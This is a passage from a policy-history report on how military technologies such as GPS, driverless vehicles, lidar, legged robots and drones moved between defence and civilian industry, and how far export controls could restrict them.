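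Wartime experience also weakened the department's case. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 it did not have enough military receivers, so it bought more than 10,000 civilian ones and switched Selective Availability off to make them more accurate. It switched it off again during the Haiti operation of 1994. These were operations in which the error might have seemed most useful, although McLaughlin explains that American commanders thought neither opponent could exploit GPS.

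Experts disagreed about what to do next. The National Research Council recommended setting the error to zero at once and, after three years, giving up the option to restore it. Pace and colleagues found no compelling economic or security reason either to keep degrading the signal in peacetime or to stop. They advised against an immediate change and wanted to keep the option of degrading the signal in wartime. President Clinton's policy of March 1996 was closer to their view. He intended to end the degradation within a decade, after giving the armed forces time to prepare.

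Selective Availability ended sooner, just after midnight Washington time on 2 May 2000. Existing receivers worldwide became accurate to within 10 to 20 metres or better without modification. The feature had always applied everywhere, so the government could not degrade the signal for a hostile country without also degrading it for friendly ones. The military turned instead to methods of denying GPS within a particular region. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, which made ending Selective Availability much harder to reverse.

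### Receivers, exports and limits on speed

Export controls on receivers were also loosened. Before September 1991, American manufacturers needed individual licences for 50 to 60 percent of their GPS exports, and they complained that foreign competitors faced fewer restrictions. The Commerce Department then loosened controls on ordinary civilian receivers but kept strict controls on military receivers and on antennas that resist jamming. Afterwards, about 80 percent of exports needed no individual licence. Foreign armies were among the customers for civilian-type equipment, which Magnavox, an American manufacturer, had sold to more than 60 military forces. Companies in India and South Africa made their own receivers.

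One restriction survived because it affects very few civilians. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that coordinate limits on missile exports, covers airborne receivers that work at more than 600 metres per second. An older limit combined a speed of 515 metres per second with an altitude of 18 kilometres. Many manufacturers program civilian receivers to stop giving a position beyond such limits. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres per second, whereas the advanced missile that Pace and colleagues modelled reaches 2,400. Among civilians, the limits have mainly affected hobbyists with high-altitude balloons, whose receivers sometimes shut down at 18 kilometres even though they were moving slowly.

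The limit takes little effort to impose, but anyone who can build a receiver or rewrite its software can leave it out. It also doesn't stop cruise missiles and drones that fly no faster than an airliner, and cruise missiles were the greater worry in the RAND study.

### What civilians gained, and what the military gained from them

The first civilian receiver cost $150,000 and took two people to carry. Surveyors bought the early models because they could wait for the few satellites in orbit to come into view, and because GPS cut the cost of some surveys by 80 to 90 percent. Their purchases paid for further development. By the mid-1990s a handheld receiver cost less than $150, and civilian receivers outnumbered military ones ten to one.

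Annual sales were $85 million in 1990, and an industry group forecast more than $8 billion for 2000, with the military accounting for less than 3 percent. Sales understate the value of GPS because most users get far more from the signal than they pay for the chip. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (2019) that GPS had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, most of it after 2010. That estimate depends heavily on what people would have used instead, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from ending Selective Availability. Pace and colleagues expected falling prices to expand the market more than better accuracy would, and cheap chips and smartphones did spread in the same years.

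The armed forces also gained some benefit from civilian production, an effect known as spin-on. A 1975 study for the Defense Department estimated that military receivers would cost about $25,000 on average. In 1993 the department bought 13,999 handheld receivers for about $1,565 each. Neither price is adjusted for inflation. The two figures cover different kinds of equipment, and electronics in general became cheaper, but McLaughlin attributes a large part of the saving to production for civilians.

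### Did fear of denial create rival systems?

Other governments have built their own satellite navigation systems. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its system, GLONASS, in 1982, and India launched the first of its regional system, NavIC, in 2013. The European Union's Galileo started initial services in 2016. China's BeiDou began with regional coverage and completed its global network in 2020. A common explanation is that these governments feared the United States would degrade GPS or switch it off.

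Some evidence for this appeared while Selective Availability was still running. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a joint summary by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council, warned that the policy sustained foreign doubts about the American commitment and encouraged talk of alternatives. Pace and colleagues thought a true competitor was unlikely as long as the United States kept GPS reliable and free, because a free service is hard to compete with.

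The United States kept GPS reliable and free and also ended Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the civilian signal, but other governments still went ahead with their own systems. European ministers approved Galileo's development in 2002 and India approved its system in 2006, both after the error had ended. A broader fear of depending on a system run by a foreign military fits these dates much better than Selective Availability, which cannot have been the main cause. Pace and colleagues had noted that foreign users were more concerned about Defense Department control than about whether Selective Availability was on.

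The evidence that particular incidents prompted these systems is weaker. Chinese accounts describe missiles going astray during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 after a loss of GPS, but Chinese engineers had already proposed a national system in 1983, and the government had approved one in 1994. A popular story in India traces NavIC to 1999, when the United States supposedly refused to provide GPS data during fighting with Pakistan. A refusal could have strengthened the case for NavIC, but the government did not approve the system until seven years later. Each government also had other motives. China wanted to guide its own weapons, Europe wanted contracts for its space industry, and all of them wanted secure signals for official use. Fear of being denied GPS was probably a cause everywhere, but it is hard to show that it was decisive, except perhaps in Europe, where civilians led the project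 and independence from GPS was a central argument for it.

These systems have reduced American leverage. Ordinary phones now combine signals from several of them, so degrading GPS alone would harm an enemy much less than it would have in 1995.

### Jamming and spoofing

Armed forces now mostly block satellite navigation locally, as the National Research Council recommended. A jammer transmits radio noise that overwhelms the satellites' signals. This takes little power because the signals are extremely weak, around 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, after travelling about 20,000 kilometres. In 1994 a Magnavox manager showed a conference two homemade jammers slightly larger than a cigarette packet. He claimed that each could block every civilian GPS receiver within ten miles using a tenth of a watt.

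Spoofing is a more sophisticated attack in which the attacker broadcasts imitation satellite signals, causing the receiver to calculate a false position without any obvious sign of trouble. The civilian code is public, which makes it easier to imitate than the military one.

Both methods also affect civilians. In 2024 the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month because interference had disrupted landing approaches that depended on GPS. Aircraft over the eastern Mediterranean have picked up false signals that placed them at Beirut airport. Galileo now adds digital signatures to its civilian data so that suitable receivers can detect some forgeries, but signatures do not help against jamming. The additional satellites are also of little use near a jammer, because GPS, Galileo and BeiDou all broadcast civilian signals on the same main frequency.

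## Ground robots and self-driving cars: contracts, prizes and people

DARPA, an American military agency, did much to start the self-driving car industry. It held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and some of the contestants then went to work at Google. But the American government has no control over self-driving cars comparable to its control of the GPS signal.

The races followed from a defence law for fiscal year 2001, in which Congress set a goal that one third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. In a 2002 report, the National Research Council judged the goal unachievable, according to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2015). Congress had also allowed DARPA to award cash prizes, and the agency decided to use them to speed up work on driverless vehicles. DARPA (2014) later said its longer-term aim was to replace human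 drivers on dangerous jobs such as supply convoys.

### Three races

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of closed streets |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, one of them over the time limit | 6 |
| Prize money | $1 million | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Winner | None | Stanford | Carnegie Mellon |

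On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles set off from Barstow, California, with ten hours to complete the course. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse when it came to some sagebrush, and a few never moved. Carnegie Mellon University's entry went farthest, covering about 7 miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. Nobody won the prize, and the next day DARPA announced a second race.

DARPA (2006) described the rules of that race in a report to Congress. The vehicles had to drive themselves the whole way, with nobody on board, while DARPA staff followed with an emergency stop switch. Team leaders had to be US citizens. Teams could not charge their costs to a government contract, and they could use government-funded software or test ranges only if every other team could too. Two hours before the start, teams received the exact route as a file of 2,935 points, with a speed limit and a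 width for the corridor between them, so the vehicles did not have to plan a route. In *Stanley*, their account of the winning car, Thrun and colleagues describe the race as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at high speed.

Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the faster of two Carnegie Mellon vehicles. TerraMax, a large truck entered by the military vehicle maker Oshkosh, stopped overnight in the desert and finished the next day. All but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. The courses differed, so the distances are not an exact measure of progress, but an easier course can hardly explain a jump from 7 miles to 132.

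In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California, added traffic and called it the Urban Challenge. According to DARPA's page on the race, 30 cars with professional drivers shared the roads with the robots. Teams received a map two days ahead but the list of checkpoints only five minutes before the start, so the vehicles had to choose their own routes. They also had to obey California's traffic rules. Officials stopped TerraMax just before it drove into a building, and the entries from Cornell and MIT collided at low speed. Stanford's new car, Junior, finished a minute before Carnegie Mellon's Boss, but DARPA also counted traffic offences and placed Boss first. According to The American Surveyor's *Laser Scanning* (2008), Boss won $2 million, Junior $1 million and Virginia Tech's Odin $500,000.

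Prizes were only part of what DARPA spent on the races. The 2005 race cost it about $7.8 million to run, on top of the $2 million prize. For 2007 it also chose eleven teams for grants of up to $1 million each, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked* by PAVE, one of the other entrants. In return the government received limited rights to use the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots to take on urban driving*. The grants could have totaled $11 million, about three times the prize money reported in GPS World's *Driving for Dollars*. The 2005 race is therefore much better evidence of what a prize can do alone, though the teams still paid most of their own costs. Stanford had about 50 people and help from a Volkswagen research laboratory, while the leader of another team, CyberRider, paid for its entry himself.

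### What the cars learned to do

DARPA concluded that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically capable of finishing, and called the contest "in large measure a software race". Stanley was an ordinary Volkswagen Touareg whose throttle and brakes already worked electronically. The team added a motor to turn the steering column, a roof rack of sensors and six computers in the boot.

Sebastian Thrun, a leader of the Stanford team, described the car's software in *Toward Robotic Cars*. The software first estimated the car's position, direction and speed from GPS, motion sensors and the rotation of its wheels. Five laser scanners measured the shape of the ground ahead, and the software treated anything that stuck up as a possible obstacle. A small error in the position estimate could make flat ground look like a step, so the software marked an obstacle only if it was sufficiently likely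 to be real, given the possible errors.

Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles only within about 26 metres. At 40 miles per hour a car covers that distance in a second and a half, and on gravel it needs longer than that to stop. A camera has a much longer range, but its images do not directly distinguish a track from a ditch. Stanley's software therefore used the laser data to interpret the camera images. It noted the colour and texture of the patch just ahead that the lasers had found to be clear, then searched the rest of the picture for similar ground. It repeated this ten times a second, so it could adjust when the track changed from grey gravel to brown sand. The method extended the range at which the car could detect obstacles by up to 200 metres, and Thrun considered it essential to driving safely at nearly 40 miles per hour.

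For city driving, Junior also had to look in every direction and tell a parked car from a moving one. It detected movement by comparing successive laser scans. If a spot was empty in one scan and occupied in the next, something had probably moved there. It found the painted lane markings by measuring how strongly the road reflected infrared light, which reduced the error in its position from about a metre to a few centimetres. When it got stuck behind a blockage, it waited for a while and then gradually allowed manoeuvres that it would normally avoid, such as a U-turn in several stages.

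Thrun was enthusiastic about robotic cars but did not think the races had produced a usable one. None of the races had included roadworks or newly changed streets. He wrote that the components would have to become "orders of magnitude more reliable".

### From the races to Waymo

Google started its self-driving car project in early 2009, a little over a year after the last race. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), Google's founders challenged the first engineers to complete ten 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.

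People were the main thing that civilian self-driving work gained from the DARPA races. Google announced in 2010 that it had recruited some of the best engineers from the races (reproduced in Metasurfing, 2010). It named Chris Urmson, technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007, Mike Montemerlo, who led Stanford's software work in 2005, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle. Thrun led the project. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2010), eight of the roughly 15 people then on the project had present or past ties to the university. Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* called the project "very much an offshoot of the DARPA challenges".

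Turning the skills into a business took much longer. Waymo opened a service with no one in the driver's seat to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, thirteen years after the Urban Challenge. It has grown quickly since then. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025 and service in 15 American cities by October 2026. In February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

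The business still depends on investors. The division of Google's parent company that contains Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed the state regulator's figures for the same quarter. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier, but over the quarter its cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles with no passenger. Remote staff had to help a stopped car about four times per hundred rides.

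Military use has gone more slowly. Oshkosh demonstrated a driverless army supply truck in January 2006, three months after the desert race, using technology developed for TerraMax. In 2014 DARPA still listed only continuing development work for the Marine Corps, and the armed forces fell far short of the goal of one third by 2015. One likely reason is that an army has to drive wherever it is fighting, while a taxi company can choose its cities and map them in advance. DARPA had warned in 2006 that driving safely among soldiers in a town remained an unsolved problem.

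Controls probably could not have kept this technology from civilian industry. In 2005 the teams worked at their own expense, so DARPA had no research contract through which it could require secrecy. DARPA also published every team's technical paper so that others could learn from it. The 2007 grants gave the government a right to use the technology, which is much weaker than a right to stop others from using it. Export rules do not apply when an American engineer moves from a university in Pittsburgh to a company in California, and the deemed export rule exempts published research.

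Secrecy would also have had to cover work that DARPA did not pay for. In 1995 a Mercedes equipped by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove to Denmark and back, steering itself most of the way with a safety driver on board. A civilian European programme provided much of the money for this line of research. Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vans since the 1980s, partly with DARPA funding, so the field already existed before the races. The races seem to have brought the right people together and shown investors that the problem was solvable, which probably saved some years.

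### The spinning laser

The most useful component to come out of the races began with a team that did badly. Team DAD, from Morgan Hill, California, covered 26 miles in 2005 and came twelfth. Its leaders were the brothers David and Bruce Hall, whose company, Velodyne, made loudspeakers. They had built a new kind of lidar, a sensor that sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes:

distance = speed of light × time until the echo ÷ 2

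A lidar echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. Most lidars of the time swept a single beam across the scene, so Stanley needed five to look forwards. The Halls mounted 64 lasers and detectors on a rotating head, so one device could measure the surroundings in every direction several times a second.

DARPA's 2006 report noted that the Velodyne team was looking for military customers, but its first buyers were rival teams. Five of the six vehicles that finished the 2007 Urban Challenge carried Velodyne's sensor, according to the company's own announcement, *Velodyne Lidar Tops Winning Urban Challenge Vehicles* (Business Wire, 2007). Google's first cars also had a laser that scanned all around them. In this case the technology spread through a part, which went from a contestant's prototype to its competitors' vehicles in only two years.

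The early lidar sensors cost about $75,000 each, which was acceptable for a research car but too much for a family car. Chinese companies did most to bring the price down. Hesai, founded in Shanghai in 2014, announced in late 2024 that it would sell a car sensor for less than $200. That sensor covers only the view ahead, so the two prices are not for the same product, but the drop is still very large. Chinese carmakers had begun fitting lidar to ordinary cars, and their orders let suppliers reduce costs by producing in volume, much as missile and spacecraft orders had done for American chipmakers in the 1960s. Velodyne sued Hesai for patent infringement in 2019 and settled the next year in exchange for licence payments. In 2023 Velodyne merged into a rival, Ouster. Chinese firms now dominate the market for lidar in cars.

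The US government has responded mainly by restricting what Americans buy. In January 2024 the Defense Department put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies, a label Hesai disputes, and that December Congress passed a law barring the department from buying Chinese lidar starting in mid-2026. Such rules can reduce American dependence on a Chinese supplier, or the risk that a sensor collects data for a foreign government, but they do not take any capability away from China.

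An export control would have been most likely to work in the years just after 2007, when Velodyne had few competitors for this type of sensor. Even then, Velodyne's published patents described the design, and other countries had skilled lidar makers, including the German firm SICK, which supplied Stanley's lasers. A ban would also have cost Velodyne foreign sales when it most needed them. It might have delayed Chinese producers for a few years, but demand from China's car industry would have remained.

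### iRobot and the Roomba

iRobot sold a military robot and a household robot at the same time, and the household one is often described as a spin-off from the military one. Three roboticists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rodney Brooks, Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, founded the company in 1990. In 1998 it won a DARPA contract that led to the PackBot, a small tracked robot that soldiers could carry and send into buildings or caves. American troops used it in Afghanistan in 2002. The Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that cost about $200, went on sale that September.

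The Roomba and the PackBot were less closely connected than their dates suggest. Joe Jones, one of the Roomba's inventors, had built a prototype robot vacuum at MIT in 1989, before iRobot existed. The PackBot was a remotely controlled machine on tracks, built to survive rough treatment, and little of its hardware was useful for the Roomba. Commercial partners contributed a good deal. The company learned about floor cleaning from a project with the cleaning products firm SC Johnson, and about cheap manufacturing from making toys with Hasbro.

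Defence research did contribute to the software. The founders have said that the Roomba's way of covering a floor drew on work on mine-hunting robots, which also had to cover an area without a map. Brooks's research at MIT, which showed how simple reactions to sensors could produce useful behaviour, also had some DARPA and Navy funding. Military contracts gave the company income while it looked for a consumer product. This research and income helped, but a robot vacuum would have arrived without them, since Electrolux of Sweden had put one on sale in 2001.

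A control on the PackBot would hardly have affected the Roomba, or the companies that later copied it. Chinese manufacturers could buy a Roomba in a shop and take it apart, and they eventually offered better navigation for less money. iRobot sold its military business, including the PackBot, to an American investment firm in 2016. Amazon agreed to buy the rest of the company for $1.7 billion in 2022 but withdrew in January 2024 after European regulators objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan that gave ownership, without the PackBot, to Picea, its main creditor and the Chinese manufacturer of its vacuums.

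### Boston Dynamics and cheap legged robots

Boston Dynamics depended on military money for much longer. Marc Raibert founded it in 1992, after years of research, partly funded by DARPA, on hopping and walking machines. In 2005 the company presented BigDog, a four-legged robot meant to carry soldiers' equipment over ground too rough for wheels. The Marine Corps tested a larger successor but shelved it in 2015, largely because its petrol engine was loud enough to give away a patrol's position.

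DARPA also used Boston Dynamics' machines in its Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015, in which robots attempted disaster-relief tasks. It supplied several teams with the company's humanoid robot, Atlas, so that they could concentrate on software.

The military never became a large customer for walking robots, and civilian owners paid for the next stage. Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013, SoftBank of Japan agreed to take it over in 2017, and the South Korean carmaker Hyundai acquired control in 2021 in a deal that valued it at $1.1 billion. Spot, a quieter electric robot for inspecting factories and building sites, went on general sale for $74,500 in 2020, 15 years after BigDog. The link between the two robots was chiefly the skill of one group of engineers, since Spot has neither BigDog's engine nor its hydraulic legs. The US government can block foreign takeovers on security grounds,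 but both foreign buyers came from allied countries.

Competition came from China, where Wang Xingxing built an electric four-legged robot as a student in Shanghai and founded Unitree in 2016. By 2023 the company was selling a robot dog from $1,600, and the following year it offered a humanoid from $16,000. The cheapest models are less robust than Spot and carry much less, but universities and hobbyists can afford them. Electric motors, batteries and small computers were already cheap because other consumer products, including drones, used them.

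These robots have since been used in military exercises, which is a case of spin-on. During joint training with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. In 2025 Chinese state television showed infantry training with heavier armed machines, which it called "robot wolves", and the army displayed them at its parade in Beijing that September. A state arms manufacturer made the wolves, so they are not simply armed copies of a consumer product. Walking robots are slow and have a short battery life, and drills and parades are weak evidence of how well they would do under fire.

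Manufacturers' promises offer limited protection. In October 2022 Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or help customers to do so. But a buyer can attach a weapon without the maker's help. American export controls would not have prevented this either, because Unitree designs and builds its robots in China. A ban on selling advanced chips to Unitree could limit some of its models, but a robot needs only modest computing power to walk.

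## Drones: from military aircraft to consumer products and back to the battlefield

The Predator, a military drone with a wingspan of about 15 metres, came out of American defence contracts in the 1980s and 1990s. Small quadcopters, which fly on four propellers, are also called drones but share little of that history. They came mainly from hobbyists and consumer electronics firms. Armies later adopted these small civilian drones by the million, in one of the clearest cases of spin-on. They are also hard to regulate through export controls, because governments wrote the main international rules with missiles and large aircraft in mind.

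### The Predator

Abraham Karem, an aeronautical engineer who had emigrated from Israel, built an early ancestor of the Predator in his California garage. In a joint programme with the Navy, DARPA then paid his company to develop a long-endurance drone called Amber. In 1988, Amber flew for more than 38 hours without landing, according to DARPA's *UAVs*. The Defense Department cancelled it anyway, and Karem's company went bankrupt. General Atomics, a Californian defence contractor, bought the aircraft.

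The CIA took up the design during the war in Bosnia. In 1993 James Woolsey, the agency's new director, wanted continuous video of the fighting, which American satellites could watch for only a few minutes a day. The Defense Department's drone office offered a project that would take more than a year and cost at least $100 million. A team inside the CIA had been working separately on a radio relay that would let a drone send back pictures from far beyond sight of its ground station. The team combined the relay with General Atomics's GNAT 750, Amber's successor, and had it flying over Bosnia in roughly six months, even though one of the first two aircraft crashed in the California desert. This account comes from *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone* by Strickland, who was Woolsey's staff officer for the project and so has some reason to favour the CIA's side.

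General Atomics won a DARPA contract for the Predator in January 1994, and the aircraft first flew that July. A year later it was monitoring Serbian installations from Albania, according to *General Atomics RQ/MQ-1 Predator*. The United States armed it with missiles in 2001.

Military and intelligence agencies paid for most of this development and remain the main customers. NASA used a version of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, to map California wildfires in 2007, and American border agents fly another version. Private buyers have had little use for an aircraft that costs millions of dollars and needs special permission to fly in the same airspace as airliners, so large drones have led to fewer civilian products than GPS has.

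### Where quadcopters came from

A quadcopter steers by changing the speed of its propellers. If the rear pair speeds up, the aircraft tips forward and its thrust pulls it along. Quadcopters are unstable, and no pilot could correct four motors quickly enough, so a small computer reads motion sensors hundreds of times a second and adjusts each motor. The idea of a four-rotor aircraft dates from the 1920s, but cheap ones weren't possible until there were lightweight sensors, processors and batteries.

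Other industries paid for those parts. Tiny motion sensors went into car airbags, then into game controllers and smartphones, and mass production for phones made them very cheap. Phones also created the demand for small cameras and satellite navigation chips. Laptop and phone makers improved lithium batteries, and model aircraft enthusiasts bought light electric motors. In 2010 the French company Parrot released the AR.Drone, a $299 quadcopter that people flew with a phone.

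Hobbyists wrote much of the early flight software. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, started the online forum DIY Drones in 2007. One member, Jordi Muñoz, had steadied a toy helicopter with sensors from a Nintendo game controller. The two founded the company 3D Robotics. Forum members developed ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that anyone could copy and improve. Researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich started another open-source autopilot, PX4.

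Defence money contributed to consumer drones, mostly indirectly. The US military built GPS and was an early buyer of integrated circuits. DARPA paid for research on miniature sensors in the 1990s, and military research offices supported some of the university laboratories that studied how to control quadcopters. But the companies that turned these parts into a product relied mainly on private investors and civilian customers. When DARPA ran a contest for small drones in 2012, no team completed the test, and the agency did not award the $100,000 prize. A percentage for defence's share of the funding would mean little, because it would depend on how much of the cost of GPS was assigned to a $299 toy drone.

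As a result, the American government had no research contract it could have used to restrict the quadcopter. The sensors and batteries were on sale around the world for other purposes, and the software was already public.

### How DJI took the consumer market

Frank Wang founded DJI in 2006, while he was a student in Hong Kong, and moved it to Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry. The company first sold flight controllers to hobbyists who built their own aircraft. In January 2013 it released the Phantom, a $679 quadcopter that came almost ready to fly. DJI's revenue rose from about $4 million in 2011 to $130 million in 2013.

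DJI designed its own motors, cameras and stabilisers, and its engineers worked close to the factories that made the parts. It could release a new model every few months and cut the price of the old one. Its main American rival, 3D Robotics, launched the Solo in 2015 for about $1,000 without a camera, and the drone had problems with its GPS and camera mount. By 2016, 3D Robotics had stopped making consumer drones. The camera maker GoPro left the market in 2018. In 2019, DJI released the Mavic Mini for $399 and designed it to weigh 249 grams, one gram below the weight at which American owners had to register a drone.

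By industry estimates, DJI held around three quarters of the American market in the early 2020s, and 70 percent or more of the consumer market worldwide. The figures vary depending on whether analysts count sales, revenue or registered aircraft, but DJI was far ahead of the next firm on all three. It was still the world's largest drone maker in August 2026, according to Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*.

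### Islamic State, then Ukraine and Russia

At first, Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, used consumer drones to scout and to film propaganda. In October 2016 one of its drones exploded and killed two Kurdish fighters near Mosul. Within months the group was attacking Iraqi troops from the air. General Raymond Thomas, the head of American special operations forces, said in 2017 that about 70 drones had flown in 24 hours during the battle for Mosul, and that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped. DJI programmed its drones not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria, but the restriction didn't affect drones without the new software. Iraqi forces still retook Mosul in July 2017.

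Ukraine's use began in a similar way, with volunteers who bought consumer drones and gave them to soldiers. People had used these drones to film weddings, and a Ukrainian commander quoted in The Week's *Death from above* said, "We call them celebration drones". Both armies then adopted first-person-view (FPV) drones, which came from hobby racing. The pilot steers wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Morgan's *Harnessing Innovation* describes how Ukraine first relied on imported FPV models and now makes its own.

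Published figures on production are hard to compare, because they mix purchases, plans and annual rates.

| Period | Number | What it counts | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 1.5 million | Drones that Ukraine's defence ministry bought | The ministry |
| 2024 | More than 1.5 million | Russian production of all types | President Putin |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | FPV drones that Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy | The ministry |
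| July 2026 | 10 million a year | Ukrainian production of drones | President Zelensky |
| 2026 | 8 to 9 million | Ukrainian production of FPV drones | A Ukrainian news report |

Zelensky's figure comes from *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), which also reports that he wants to reach 20 million. The last row is from РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. The two figures are roughly consistent if most Ukrainian drones are FPV models. All of these numbers come from people with an interest in reporting high figures, and outsiders can't audit the factories because they are hidden to avoid missile strikes.

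Procurement data support this. The Ukrainian defence ministry's purchasing agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many (Powers, 2026). The article's headline, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, contains two errors. An increase to 3.7 times is a rise of 270 percent, and the figure measures deliveries to one agency, not production. Deliveries can grow faster than production if the agency takes over purchases that others used to make.

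### How many casualties drones cause

Most recent estimates put drones' share of casualties in the Ukraine war between 70 and 80 percent. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, gave that range for both sides in January 2026, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). An analysis in The Kyiv Independent attributes around 80 percent to small drones. The share was under 10 percent at the start of the full-scale war in 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026), which summarises Reuters reporting.

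None of these figures comes from complete medical records, and the sources may share some of the same informants. Drones also film their attacks, so armies have better evidence of those hits than of deaths from shelling. The categories overlap too, since artillery often fires at targets that drones have found. These problems make the exact percentage doubtful, but the rise is too large for them to explain. Equipment losses also support it. *Europe and Ukraine*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, records that RUSI's Jack Watling attributed to drones two thirds of one year's destruction of Russian tanks, vehicles and other hardware.

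When an army runs short of shells, its artillery causes fewer casualties, so the share caused by drones rises even if drones cause no more than before. Ukraine had serious shell shortages, notably in early 2024.

The price of a small drone can also understate the cost of destroying a tank. The Week compares a $400 drone with the $2 million tank it can destroy, but many drones miss, lose their radio link or fail to stop the tank. If only one in twenty succeeded, the drones would cost $8,000 per tank destroyed, before pilots' pay and training, which is still far less than the price of the tank.

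### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which also limits fast GPS receivers, has been the main international agreement on drone exports. Seven governments founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and each member issues its own export licences. China has promised to follow some of its guidelines but is not a member.

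The regime treats a drone as a kind of missile. Category I covers aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members have agreed to a "strong presumption" that they will refuse to export them. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load, and governments decide on these exports case by case. The payload threshold was based on the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and the range threshold on the distance across a small theatre of war.

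A consumer quadcopter falls far below both. DJI's Mavic 3 of 2021 weighs about 0.9 kilograms and can fly about 30 kilometres on one battery. The dual-use list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to COCOM, comes closer to covering it. The list includes drones that can fly beyond the pilot's sight for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also take off in gusts of 46 kilometres per hour. DJI rates the Mavic 3 for 46 minutes and for winds of about 43 kilometres per hour. Lower thresholds would have covered many civilian camera drones but had little effect on DJI, because China belongs to neither group.

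The presumption of refusal held back American sales of large drones. The United States sold Reapers to a few close allies but turned down or delayed requests from Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All three bought armed drones from China, which has sold them to more than a dozen countries. Turkey had its own success with the Bayraktar TB2, whose payload of about 150 kilograms keeps it out of Category I. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian armour and artillery in 2020. *Proliferated Drones*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the American limits did not stop the spread of drones but made it harder for American firms to compete.

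In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour as if they were in Category II. Cruise missiles generally fly faster than that and the Reaper flies much slower, so the speed limit separated aircraft from missiles fairly well. The regime amends its rules only by consensus, and other members had not agreed to the change, so the administration reinterpreted the rules for US exports. It then proposed to sell 18 of the newest Reapers to the United Arab Emirates for about $3 billion, but the talks stalled under President Biden over the terms of a larger arms package. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and announced that it would review large drones the same way as crewed military aircraft.

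The 2020 change removed a legal obstacle but produced few quick sales, because buyers still had to satisfy Congress and negotiate for years, and by then they had other suppliers. Both changes applied only to large aircraft. Morgan, who wants the United States to arm its Asian partners with cheap commercial technology, complains that American licensing remains slow and opaque for that technology too.

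Long-range attack drones are between the two extremes. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia now builds as the Geran, carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms more than 1,000 kilometres. It would be a Category II item if Iran were a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Investigators have found many Western commercial chips in the wreckage. Most are ordinary parts that are also used in household goods, and distributors resell them without knowing the final buyer.

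### DJI's halt and China's limits

DJI stopped selling in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it opposed any military use of its products. This was unusual for a Chinese company, but it made little difference because soldiers, charities and traders bought DJI drones from shops in other countries and carried them across the border.

The Chinese government has much more power over the trade, because Chinese factories make a large share of the world's small motors, batteries, cameras and magnets. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for some high-performance drones and for parts such as certain engines and thermal cameras, and it added a temporary control on some consumer models. A year later it lifted the temporary control, tightened the rules on parts and banned the export of any civilian drone that the seller knew was for military use.

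These rules have raised prices and caused delays for Ukrainian manufacturers, but production has still grown several times over since the rules began. Intermediaries in other countries bought parts, and Ukrainian firms learned to make more of them, though in 2025 they still depended on China for many motors, batteries and magnets. The rules also seem to have affected Ukraine more than Russia. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while continuing to sell them to Russia. China denied helping either side's war effort.

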